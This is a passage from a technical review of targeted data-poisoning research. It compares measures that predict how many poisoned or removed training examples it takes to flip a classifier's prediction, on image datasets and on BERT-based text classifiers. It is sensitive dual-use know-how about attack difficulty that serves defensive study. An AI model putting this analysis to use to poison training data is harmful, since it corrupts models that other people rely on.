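| 1% | 500 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.638 | 1.000 |
| 1.5% | 750 | – | – | 0.700 | – |
| 2% | 1,000 | – | – | 0.775 | – |
| 3% | 1,500 | – | – | 0.713 | – |
| 5% | 2,500 | – | – | 0.725 | – |

The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA dogs grows from under three points at a 1% budget to 40 points at 0.1%. High-EPA dogs do resist more, but gradient matching with 500 poisons is strong enough that a ceiling effect hides the difference at 1%. This suggests that the weak correlation for random planes might also be stronger at a smaller budget, though nobody seems to have checked.

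In the second test, the attack flipped low-EPA images 70% of the time with 50 poisons. It flipped high-EPA images 72.5% of the time with 2,500 poisons, which is fifty times as many and half of all the training images in the poison class. Raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% added only seven successes in 80 runs, and most of that gain came by 1.5%.

Xu and colleagues infer that difficulty is "largely intrinsic to the target". That doesn't quite follow, because gradient matching itself may be causing the plateau. Adding poisons does not guarantee that their combined gradient aligns better. A limit in the method is plausible because, in earlier experiments, bullseye polytope flipped many images that had survived feature collision at the same budget. Showing that these ten images are themselves resistant would require attacking them with several methods at 5% and finding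 that every method levels off.

For high-EPA dogs, however, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 96% as the budget increased from 0.1% to 0.75%, so the extra poison made up for nearly all of their added difficulty. An image's resistance to a larger budget seems to depend on more than a high EPA for its class.

### The reversal on TinyImageNet

Xu and colleagues have published two conflicting results for EPA on TinyImageNet. The first is in the September 2025 version, which Xu and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and the second is in the September 2026 version. Both tests used images from the first class, two poison classes and a budget of 0.05%, which is 50 training images. They computed EPA from only eight clean runs per image. The attack success rates were:

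| Version and EPA group | Gradient matching, poison class 1 | Bullseye polytope, poison class 1 | Gradient matching, poison class 2 | Bullseye polytope, poison class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, high | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.344 |
| 2025, low | 0.812 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| 2026, high | 0.656 | 0.719 | 0.781 | 0.594 |
| 2026, middle | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.938 | 0.688 |
| 2026, low | 0.250 | 0.344 | 0.531 | 0.750 |

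In the 2025 version, low-EPA images were easier to flip in all four comparisons, and Xu and colleagues wrote that the results "again confirm" EPA's predictive power. In the 2026 version, low-EPA images were harder to flip in three of the four. Xu and colleagues report there that EPA does not consistently track difficulty on this dataset, and they don't mention the earlier result.

Small sample size is the first explanation to consider. The 2025 groups had four images each. The figure of 0.188 has a standard deviation of 0.375, which is possible only if one image flipped in six of its eight runs and the other three never flipped. The 2026 figures are also multiples of 1/32, so those groups probably had four images too. With so few images, a single unusual one can move the average by up to 25 percentage points. But the change is large and affects both attacks, so the choice of images may not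 fully explain it. A change in the training set-up between the versions could also have contributed.

Xu and colleagues suggest underfitting as the cause. With so few training images per class, the networks may never learn the classes properly, making their predictions during training too noisy to be informative. They also say the dataset's classes are more varied and harder to separate. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the dataset was just as small in 2025, when EPA appeared to work.

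The number of classes might also matter because an image that networks keep getting wrong has only nine possible wrong labels on CIFAR-10 but 199 on TinyImageNet, and only one of those 199 counts as a success for the attacker. An image that networks misclassify as dozens of different classes may be no closer to poison class 1 than an image they usually classify correctly, and the attacker has to make the poison class outscore more alternatives. The 2026 figures for gradient matching fit this loosely, since the middle group was the easiest to flip and the low group the hardest, but four images per group are too few to establish it. A test with 50 images per group from several classes would give much stronger evidence, but it would take a lot of computing time, at up to three hours and ten minutes per run.

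For now, the evidence that EPA predicts difficulty comes from CIFAR-10.

### Other measures of difficult images

EPA resembles several older scores developed for purposes other than poisoning. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a training image that it had classified correctly at the previous check. EPA instead measures the fraction of training during which a network classifies an image correctly, so an image that the network learns late and never forgets has a lowered EPA but no forgetting events.

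Results from Toneva and colleagues support one assumption behind EPA, that difficulty is a stable property of an image in a given dataset rather than an accident of one run. Forgetting counts from two CIFAR-10 runs with different random starts had an average correlation of 0.89. When they added up the counts over two separate sets of five runs, the correlation rose to 0.98. Across five runs, networks never forgot 15,628 of the 50,000 training images after first learning them.

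Some test images may resist poisoning because many training images resemble them. The training images that networks never forget tend to be obvious examples of their class, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten are odd or ambiguous, such as a truck against a brown background. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the training images random labels, those images became the most forgotten. If test images behave the same way, a high-EPA plane may resist because thousands of similar training images teach the network to label it "plane". The attacker would have to outweigh their influence, regardless of the image's distance from any boundary. High EPA is compatible with both explanations, distance from the boundary and support from similar images, and the experiments so far don't separate them.

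Forgetting counts could help show whether late learning or later instability makes an image vulnerable. Toneva and colleagues found that images which networks learn late also tend to be forgotten more often, but the rank correlation was only 0.56, so many images are learned late but stay stable, or are learned early but become unstable. Attacking test images of both kinds would show which trait matters.

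Researchers have used forgetting events to study the poisons in an attack. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counted how often a network forgot each poisoned training image while learning a backdoor. About a third of the poisons were forgotten at least once. Removing up to 40% of the poisons, starting with those the network never forgot, hardly reduced the attack's success. These counts help an attacker choose which poisons to keep, but they don't show which test images are hard to flip.

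Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, propose a score based on sensitivity instead of labels. At several points in training, they calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's output for the image's class. They take the variance of each pixel's value across those points, average over the pixels, and compare the result with those of other images in the same class. A high score means that the network keeps changing which parts of the image it relies on. Because the score is continuous, it could in principle rank images that networks label correctly almost from the start, which EPA can barely separate because they all score near its maximum.

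*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses training history to decide when a model should decline to answer. The method compares the final label for an input with the labels from intermediate stages of training, and rejects the input if they still disagree late in the run. Like DPS, it needs no true label. Unlike EPA, it can ignore mistakes from the first few epochs, so it would probably accept the planes with an EPA of 0.92, which flipped 90% of the time, if their only errors came at the start.

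No one seems to have published a test of whether forgetting counts, the variance of gradients or late disagreement predicts which test images resist targeted poisoning. Xu and colleagues name the variance of gradients as a possible alternative to EPA and leave the comparison to future work.

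## Predicting difficulty from the weights of a trained model

EPA gives each image a single score regardless of which wrong label the attacker wants, so it misses much of the variation in classes such as ships, where attack success depends heavily on the poison class. Xu and colleagues propose two more measures, each calculated from the weights of a trained clean model for a specific target image and poison class. The poisoning distance δ is the size of the step in those weights that makes the model assign the image to the poison class. The budget lower bound τ estimates how much poisoned data the attacker would need for training to settle on the changed weights.

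### The poisoning distance

Finding δ requires labeling the target image with the poison class and calculating the gradient of the loss for a clean network with weights w. A step against this gradient makes the network more likely to assign the image to the poison class.

> g = gradient of loss(target image, poison class; w) with respect to w
> δ = the smallest m for which a network with weights w − m·g gives the target image the poison class

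δ is the learning rate at which one training step on the mislabelled target would flip it. Gradient matching uses doctored images to imitate such steps, so a target that needs a larger step should be harder to flip.

Xu and colleagues find δ by binary search:

1. Calculate g once. Set the lower limit to 0 and leave the upper limit open.
2. Try m = 1. If the changed network predicts the poison class, make this m the upper limit. Otherwise make it the lower limit, double m, and try again until the prediction flips.
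3. Try the midpoint between the two limits. If the prediction flips there, the midpoint becomes the upper limit. If not, it becomes the lower limit.
4. Repeat step 3 until the limits are no more than 0.0001 apart, and return the upper one.

Suppose the true value is 0.119, which is typical for CIFAR-10. The image flips at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 but not at 0.0625. The search then narrows the range between 0.0625 and 0.125, and finishes after 15 trials in total. Xu and colleagues repeat the search on eight clean networks with different random starts and average the results.

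The search assumes that once a step is large enough to produce the poison class, every larger step produces it too. That holds for a linear classifier with two classes, but not necessarily for a deep network, where a very large step may produce a third label. The first step tried, at m = 1, is already about eight times the typical δ. If it produces a third label, the search moves on to even larger steps and never finds the smaller one that would have worked.

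### A classifier with two features

A small logistic classifier shows what δ depends on. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score s = w·x. It assigns the input to class 1 if s is positive and class 0 if s is negative. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into the probability of class 1.

For an input in class 1 and a poison class of 0, the gradient is σ(s)·x. A step of size m therefore changes the score to:

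> (w − m·σ(s)·x)·x = s − m·σ(s)·‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. The input reaches the boundary when the new score is zero, so:

> δ = s / (σ(s)·‖x‖²)

Let the weights be (2, 0), which means that the classifier ignores the second feature. For three inputs, the formula gives:

| Input | Score s | Distance from the boundary | δ | Length of the weight change | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
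| A = (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.89 | (1.60, −0.80) |
| B = (1.5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 2.00 | (0, 0) |
| C = (1.5, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.66 | (0.62, −0.92) |

C lies three times as far from the boundary as A but has a smaller δ because its features are larger. Larger features make the score move more for a given change in the weights. B is as far from the boundary as C, but its second feature is zero, so its score is less sensitive to the weights and it needs a larger δ.

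"Distance" is a slightly misleading name for δ, because δ is a multiple of the gradient and gradients differ in length. C's gradient is about twice as long as A's. Flipping C requires a weight change of length 1.66, while flipping A requires only 0.89, so A is easier to flip by this measure. Which input is more vulnerable therefore depends on the measure, and we can't tell from this example alone which measure is better.

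This problem is smaller when comparing poison classes for a single image. Suppose that only the last layer of a deep network changes and that the network is confident in the true class. The features are then the same for every poison class and the gradients have nearly the same length. Unless a third class gets in the way, δ is roughly:

> δ ≈ (score of the true class − score of the poison class) / (2·‖features‖²)

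In this simplified case, the easiest poison class is the one with the second-highest score. The real calculation changes every layer, so it could rank the classes differently. Comparing the ranking by δ with the ranking by score would show whether the extra computation adds any information.

A more serious limitation, shown by input B, is that δ doesn't measure how a step affects the rest of the data. The step that flips B reduces both weights to zero, so the classifier can't tell any inputs apart. In real training, the clean examples would move the weights back.

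### Deriving the budget lower bound

τ brings the clean data into the calculation. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, who wanted to know which weights an attacker can produce by adding data, and how much data that takes. They were studying attacks on a model's overall accuracy, but the argument applies to any set of weights.

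Call the weights that the attacker wants w\*. Training can settle there only if the average gradient over all the data is zero. The clean examples alone would usually push the weights somewhere else, so the poisons have to cancel that push:

> G(clean) + ε·G(poison) = 0

The two G terms are the average gradients at w\* over the clean and poisoned examples, and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Taking the inner product of both sides with w\* turns this into an equation between single numbers:

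> w\*·G(clean) = ε × (average of −w\*·g over the poisons)

Here g is the gradient from one poison. The key step is that one poison can contribute only so much to the right-hand side, however the attacker designs it. For logistic regression with two classes, the contribution is:

> t / (1 + eᵗ)

where t is the score, counted as positive if it agrees with the poison's label. A larger t at first increases the contribution. But once the model with weights w\* classifies the poison confidently, the poison has almost no gradient left. Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − 1)eᵗ = 1, so the best value is t ≈ 1.28 and the contribution there is about 0.28. The exact value is W(1/e), where Lambert's W function is defined by W(z)·e^W(z) = z.

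With c classes, a poison contributes most when its own label leads every other class by the same margin t. The contribution and its maximum are then:

> t / (1 + eᵗ/(c − 1)), with maximum W((c − 1)/e) at t = 1 + W((c − 1)/e)

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the maximum is about 1.10. Since no poison can contribute more than this, the budget must satisfy:

> ε ≥ τ = max{ w\*·G(clean) / W((c − 1)/e), 0 }

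At least one text version of the theorem, as restated by Xu and colleagues, gives the constant as W(c − 1/e), or about 1.72 for ten classes. The fraction bar was probably lost, because the derivation gives (c − 1)/e. The order of the cases is the same either way, since every CIFAR-10 value is divided by the same number.

To apply the bound to a single target, Xu and colleagues use the weights reached by the δ step as w\*. They calculate τ from one clean network instead of eight.

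### What the bound leaves out in deep networks

For a linear classifier with two classes, Lu and colleagues prove that if the attacker can use any data, no set of poisons produces the chosen weights below τ, but some set does above it. With more classes, reaching τ is still necessary but may not be sufficient, because the inner product reduces a matrix of requirements to one number.

The bound leaves out more for a deep network, because the theorem covers only the last layer and takes the features from the earlier layers as they are at w\*. The poisons must also cancel the gradients in all the earlier layers, which the bound doesn't count. Xu and colleagues write the formula with the network's full set of weights. If they calculated it that way, the proof by Lu and colleagues no longer establishes the cap on each poison's contribution.

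The inner product also measures the push from the clean data in only one direction. If that push is at right angles to w\*, τ is zero, however strongly the clean data push against the change. The bound also leaves out the pixel limit on clean-label poisons. For all these reasons, an attacker aiming for exactly w\* might need far more poison than τ.

τ can also be too high, because the attacker doesn't need to reach exactly w\*. Lu and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds if any suitable set of weights is reachable, and a great many sets of weights misclassify a given image. Some of them may be much easier to reach than the weights at the end of the δ step.

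A tiny example from the same paper shows how much the choice of weights matters. There are three training points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are positive and the middle one is negative. Logistic regression does best by ignoring position and giving every point odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "positive". Suppose an attacker wants odds of 4 to 1 instead, which means doubling the weights. The average clean gradient is then 0.133 and the one nonzero weight is 1.386, so:

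> τ = (1.386 × 0.133) / 0.278 ≈ 0.67

The attacker would need poisons amounting to 67% of the clean data. Yet both models predict "positive" for every point, and the original needs no poison. In general, shrinking a linear model's weights leaves its predictions unchanged but lowers its confidence, which reduces τ. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights of a handwritten-digit classifier, τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, their attack then reduced accuracy by 44 points, up from 23.

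An attacker can also cause most of the intended accuracy loss with a budget far below τ. In one test on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues chose weights that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 21.7 points and had a τ of 1.29. Their attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with a budget of 3%. They calculated τ with the two-class constant, which makes it about four times as high as the ten-class constant does, but 3% is less than a tenth of even the corrected threshold.

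### Evidence from simpler models

The idea behind τ, that weights are hard to reach if they fit the clean data badly, has better support in simpler models. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) studies models with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The attacker also starts by choosing target weights. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the data so far, finds the example whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target weights, and adds that example to the training data.

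They prove that after T poisons the remaining gap between the two models, measured by the largest difference in loss on any example, is at most:

> (α(T) + loss of the target weights on clean data − loss of the clean model on clean data) / (γT)

Here γ is a constant, and α(T) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T. The gap therefore shrinks as the attacker adds poisons, and it shrinks sooner if the target weights already fit the clean data fairly well.

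They also prove a lower bound, which follows from the fact that training picks the weights with the lowest total loss. If some other weights fit the clean data better than the target weights do, the poisons have to make up the difference. Leaving out the terms for regularisation, a penalty on large weights:

> number of poisons ≥ (clean loss of target weights − clean loss of other weights) / (largest advantage one poison can give the target weights)

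This has the same structure as τ. The numerator is the resistance of the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poison can do. The bound was fairly tight on a dataset of personal incomes, where Suya and colleagues used 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163 poisons to attack three groups of people and the bounds were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863. It was looser on the dog-and-fish images, where one attack used 32 poisons with a bound of 15 and another used 169 with a bound of 83.

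These bounds, too, are for particular weights. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, applied the same attack to thousands of subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs that the attacker wants misclassified together. They measured each group's difficulty by the number of poisons needed to get at least half of it misclassified. They note that the choice of target weights strongly affects how well the attack works, and that the lower bound has "no direct interpretation" for the attacker's actual goal.

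For this reason they ran the attack with many sets of target weights for each group and kept the successful attack that needed the least poison. They also tried a second pass, aimed at the weights the first pass reached. On synthetic data, the second pass produced the attack that needed the least poison in 3,736 of 12,317 cases. Xu and colleagues calculate τ for only one set of weights per case, so some of their images may look hard only because that set was a poor choice.

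Even so, Rose and colleagues found that the gap in clean loss between the clean model and the target model correlated strongly with difficulty, on both synthetic data and the income data. Groups that a model could misclassify with little added loss on the rest of the data took few poisons to flip. The experiments used linear models and targeted whole groups of inputs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to single images and deep networks, but it's good evidence that the fit to the clean data matters.

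When the two classes in the synthetic data overlapped, nearly all groups were easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, difficulty depended much more on the group. The pattern in CIFAR-10 looks somewhat similar. Images of cats and dogs, the classes with the lowest clean accuracy, flip nearly every time, while individual images of planes differ greatly in difficulty.

### Ordering the poison classes

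Xu and colleagues tested δ and τ on the same 100 images per class that they had used to test EPA. For each true class, they compared the average values for the poison classes with the lowest and highest success, again without the free combinations. If the measures work, the hardest poison class should have the higher value. Asterisks mark the cases where it didn't:

| True class | δ, hardest poison class | δ, easiest poison class | τ, hardest poison class | τ, easiest poison class |
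|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.00237 | 0.00190 |
| Car | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.00171 | 0.00097 |
| Bird | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.00237 | 0.00140 |
| Cat | 0.093 | 0.095\* | 0.00049 | 0.00043 |
| Deer | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.00221 | 0.00117 |
| Dog | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.00095 | 0.00246\* |
| Frog | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.00197 | 0.00158 |
| Horse | 0.106 | 0.137\* | 0.00081 | 0.00123\* |
| Ship | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.00336 | 0.00232 |
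| Truck | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.00130 | 0.00058 |

Each measure gets eight of the ten classes right. Coin flips would do at least that well about once in 18 attempts, so the score by itself is only moderate evidence. Each measure still does much better than counting how often clean networks predict the poison class during training, which gets just one class right.

The differences in δ are mostly too large to be noise. The standard deviation between images is 0.03 to 0.05 and each average covers close to 100 images, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.005. The difference is 0.034 for ships, and it is more than two standard errors even for cars, which have the smallest difference among the correct cases.

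The evidence for τ is weaker because its standard deviations are often larger than its averages. Where the difference between classes of images is in the predicted direction, it is clearly more than noise only for trucks, and borderline for birds and deer. For dogs, the difference is nearly three standard errors in the wrong direction.

Xu and colleagues explain the failures for cats and dogs by the small differences in attack success, since both classes flip more than 90% of the time even toward the hardest poison class. That's reasonable for cats, where the two values of δ are almost equal. It doesn't explain the failure for horses, which flip 69% of the time toward the hardest poison class and 87% of the time toward the easiest. Both measures put those two poison classes in the wrong order, δ by about five standard errors.

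Comparisons between true classes are also unreliable. Frogs have an average δ of 0.137 toward their hardest poison class and flip 83% of the time, but planes have a lower δ, 0.119, and flip only 57% of the time. The problem with gradient lengths from the two-feature example could partly explain this.

### Tests on individual images

A defender usually cares about a particular image rather than its class average. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the nine poison classes for each of the 1,000 images in pairs, 36 per image and 36,000 in total. For each pair, they calculated the difference in success rate and the difference in δ. Each case had eight training runs, so the difference in success rate could take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. They averaged the difference in δ at each of these values and found that this average was correlated with the difference in success rate.

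This shows that δ tends to be lower for the easier poison class of an image. It doesn't show how often the class with the lower δ is the easier one, because averaging thousands of pairs hides the variation between them. The share of pairs ordered correctly would be more useful for judging a single image. The total of 36,000 also suggests that the test includes combinations where a clean network already predicts the poison class. δ is close to zero for these, so they would strengthen the correlation.

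EPA is poor at ranking images with similar EPA, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether δ and τ could separate them. They split the high-EPA group into ten tiers by EPA, then again by δ and by τ, and did the same for the low-EPA group. Average attack success varied much more between tiers of δ or τ than between tiers of EPA. The two weight-based measures therefore capture differences within each group that EPA does not capture.

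The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPA. Xu and colleagues chose both groups by their EPA, so it varies little within each group, especially the high-EPA group, where every score is close to 1. EPA also has the same value for all nine poison classes of an image, while δ and τ vary with the class. Some of their advantage may therefore come from ranking poison classes instead of images. Fixing the poison class and ranking only the images would show how much.

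### τ compared with the actual budget

The average values of τ in the table run from about 0.0004 to 0.0034, or 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data, all below the 1% budget that the attacks used. On average, the bound doesn't rule out an attack on even the hardest poison classes, so τ is useful here only for ranking cases. Since τ is a minimum for reaching one set of weights, a τ of 0.2% doesn't mean that 100 poisoned images would be enough to flip the target.

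Lu and colleagues found that the two-class constant predicted their results better than the correct constant for ten classes. Using the two-class constant here would multiply every τ by about four. The average τ for ships and their hardest poison class would rise to 1.3%, which is above the budget, yet gradient matching still flipped those ships in most runs.

Even with the ten-class constant, τ must exceed 1% in some cases. For cars and their hardest poison class, τ has an average of 0.0017 and a standard deviation of 0.0062. If every value lay between 0 and 0.01, the standard deviation could be at most 0.0038. Checking whether gradient matching flipped the cars with a τ above 1% would directly test whether τ limits targeted attacks. If it did flip them, either the attack found weights that take less poison to reach than the ones at the end of the δ step, or the formula doesn't hold for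 the whole network.

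## Counting the training examples that decide a prediction

The bound τ measures, in a single number, how strongly the clean data as a whole resist a change in the weights, so it doesn't show which training images matter for a given target. Other researchers have looked for those images by removing, relabelling or adding training examples, retraining the model, and checking whether one prediction changes. If a prediction depends on only a few examples, an attacker may need little poison to change it.

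### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, wanted to predict how a network would classify one image if it had trained on different data. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. One network took 17 seconds on a GPU, so the whole set took about 59 GPU-days. For each network they recorded the margin on every test image:

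> margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

A positive margin means that the network classifies the image correctly. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of training images the network had seen:

> predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θⱼ over the training images j in the subset

This formula is the test image's datamodel. Each weight θⱼ estimates how much training image j adds to the margin. Since there are 50,000 weights to fit, a penalty on their total size pushes the unimportant ones to zero.

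The formula worked well even though it ignores interactions between training images and deep networks don't train linearly. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained networks. The weights also predicted what happened when Ilyas and colleagues removed specific images from the full training set, with a correlation of 0.96.

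Datamodels predict the margin, not just whether the label is correct, partly because for over 30% of the test images, either every network was right or every network was wrong. EPA has the same problem with easy images, which all score close to 1. The margin still varies for such images, so a datamodel might distinguish between images of planes that EPA cannot.

Suppose a network trained on the full data is equally confident about two images of frogs, each with a margin of 3.0. For the first, five training images have weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so removing all five lowers the predicted margin by 3.1, which is enough for a misclassification. For the second, a thousand training frogs have weights of 0.01 each, so just over 300 of them must be removed before the predicted margin turns negative.

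### Data support

Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. Trying every possible set is out of the question, so they let the datamodel choose what to remove. They took 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class, and did the following for each:

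1. Rank the training images by their datamodel weights.
2. Remove the top 10, train 20 networks on the rest, and average their margins on the test image. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate to find the number of removals at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that number.

The last step came from a retraining check. After removing exactly the interpolated number of training images, the retrained networks misclassified only 67% of the test images. Removing 20% more training images raised this to 92%.

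For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. For over a quarter, fewer than 100 were enough. About half needed 250 or fewer, which is 5% of the images in one class. (The paper's introduction puts this last figure at 200, which fits better with the 0.4% of the training set that it gives in both places.)

The figure for a fifth of the images may be less striking than it looks. Networks of this type get about 7% of the test set wrong with no training examples removed, and Ilyas and colleagues don't mention leaving such images out. If the sample contains the same proportion of them, about a third of that fifth were misclassified before anything was removed.

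The estimates are also upper limits. A better choice of training images might change the prediction with fewer removals, so a large estimate doesn't prove that a test image has broad support. A small estimate that passes the retraining check is more informative, because it confirms that removing a small set of training images changes the prediction.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment, but instead of removing the highest-weighted training images, they relabelled them as the incorrect class that networks already scored highest for the test image. For half of the test images, relabelling about 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction, roughly a sixth or a seventh of the number they had to remove. This makes sense because removal only takes away evidence for the true class, while relabelling also adds evidence for another.

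### Cheaper ways to find the decisive examples

Few people can train 300,000 networks to study one dataset. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang used to design poisons, estimate the effect of a removal without any retraining. Suppose that a model has reached the minimum of a convex loss on N training examples. Removing example i then changes the weights by approximately:

> (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An example moves the weights a lot if its gradient is large and points in a direction where the training loss curves only slightly. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of the model's output on a test input gives the estimated change in that output.

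Ilyas and colleagues repeated their search with other rankings in place of the datamodel weights. They tried influence functions, applied only to the last layer, and nearest neighbours, the training images whose features in the network's second-to-last layer are most similar to the test image's. They also tried TracIn, which adds up how closely the gradients of a training image and the test image align at several points in training. Gradient matching relies on the same alignment, but the attacker creates it.

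All of these did much worse than datamodels. Even the best of them called for removing over 600 training images per test image to flip a fifth of the test images, compared with 40 for datamodels. Retraining confirmed the best alternative's estimates for only 60% of the images.

Restricting influence functions to the last layer may have weakened them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for training images that a network gets right only if it has trained on them. They found 18,099 such images when they trained whole networks on CIFAR-100, but only 38 when they froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last one. Apparently, an unusual training image mostly affects the features computed by the earlier layers, and a method confined to the last layer can't detect that effect.

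Nearest neighbours may also work better than this comparison suggests. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found that neighbours in the feature space of a network trained without labels rival or beat methods that need much more compute, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They conclude that visually similar training images affect a prediction most. *TRAK* (2023) introduced another method, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than others of similar accuracy. A defender could use either method to estimate an image's support without repeating the datamodels experiment.

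### Minimal sets in text classifiers

Influence functions are more reliable for logistic regression, whose loss is convex. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used them on five two-class text problems, including film reviews, hate speech and essay grading. They estimated how much each training text affects the predicted probability for one test text, then removed the texts with the largest effects until the estimated probability crossed the threshold. A second version updates the model as if those texts had been removed and searches among them for a smaller set.

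*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) did the same for changing labels. The table shows the percentage of all test texts for which each method found a set, and the percentage for which the prediction flipped after retraining. The models used either word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Task and features | Removal: set found | Removal: flipped | Removal: average set size | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flipped |
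|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word counts | 78 | 78 | 151 | 100 | 72 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79 | 72 | 303 | 100 | 73 |
| Essays, word counts | 12 | 11 | 134 | 77 | 40 |
| Essays, BERT | 9 | 8 | 135 | 76 | 39 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67 | 60 | 415 | 99 | 87 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53 | 44 | 239 | 99 | 86 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99 | 91 | 177 | 100 | 75 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90 | 68 | 569 | 100 | 68 |
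| Emotions, word counts | 91 | 91 | 345 | – | – |
| Emotions, BERT | 83 | 71 | 327 | – | – |

The average sizes cover only the test texts for which the search found a set, so they leave out the predictions that are hardest to flip. The sizes also vary widely within each task. Many predictions would have flipped if a few dozen training texts had been removed, and some if only one had been. In one case, the model wrongly classed a favourable film review as negative because of a single negative review in the training data that also mentioned sex and drugs.

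Removing training examples hardly ever flips a prediction about an essay. Only the top tenth of essays count as "A" in this dataset, so a model trained on fewer of the others is still unlikely to predict an "A". Relabelling creates new "A" essays, which probably explains why it succeeds more often. An attacker who adds poison can similarly add examples of the class they want, so a prediction that no removal can flip may still be easy to poison.

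In the relabelling study, the sets usually contained less than 2% of the training data. Retraining with the new labels flipped between 39% and 87% of predictions on the text tasks, which contradicts the abstract's claim that relabelling this much "can always flip a prediction". The influence estimate of how many examples are needed is often too low, much as the interpolated numbers were for datamodels.

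In both studies, flipping a confident prediction tended to take a larger set of training examples, but many confident predictions could be flipped with a small set. As the share of randomly mislabelled training examples rose from zero to 30%, the relabelling sets shrank while accuracy barely changed, so a model can become easier to manipulate without doing worse on ordinary tests.

### Poison needed to flip a group

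For attacks on groups of inputs, Rose and colleagues counted how many examples an attacker has to add, which is closer to real poisoning. The attacker could choose both the features and the labels of the added examples, and the victim trained a linear support vector machine.

They generated 1,430 datasets with two features and two classes, varying how far apart the classes lay and how many labels were random. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the members of one class in each cluster as a group. They left out groups if the clean model already misclassified most of their members.

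Where the classes overlap, many points lie near the boundary, and a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify them. In one such dataset, misclassifying the hardest illustrated group took poisons equal to 3.5% of the training data. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated groups took from just over 5% to just under 36%.

Besides the gap in clean loss, which correlated strongly with difficulty, Rose and colleagues tested three other possible predictors: the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, and the size of the group. None of these three had a strong correlation with difficulty. The gap is:

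> loss difference = clean-data loss of the best model that gets the group wrong − clean-data loss of the clean model

The "best" model is the one that fits the clean training data most closely among the generated candidates that misclassify at least half of the group. The loss difference measures how much worse a model must fit the clean data to get this group wrong. If a group sits at the edge of its class, the boundary can tilt past it while changing few other predictions, so the difference is small. If other members of the class surround the group, the boundary can't pass it without misclassifying them too, and the attacker needs enough poison to outweigh all of those points.

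Distance from the decision boundary does not measure how many training examples decide a prediction. Rose and colleagues compare two groups from the same dataset that are about the same size, about equally far from the boundary, and classified perfectly by the clean model. Attacking one took twice as much poison as attacking the other. They also attacked one group with two target models. The attack needed 87 poisons with the target model that fitted the clean data better and 647 with the other.

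The same pattern held for Adult, a dataset drawn from US census records and used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Rose and colleagues used 15,682 training records, defined groups by up to three characteristics, such as occupation and sex, and tried to get low earners in each group classified as high earners. Of 4,338 groups, 2,736 required at least one poison. Difficulty again varied widely, and of the four measures only the loss difference predicted it well.

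Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, low earners were easier to flip if more people with the same characteristics were high earners, because those high earners already pull the model toward the attacker's label. But groups with similar shares of high earners still differed a lot in how many poisons they required. Flipping female clerical workers listed as "not in family" took poisons equal to 7% of the training data, or about 1,100 records, while flipping those listed as "unmarried" took 2%, or about 310.

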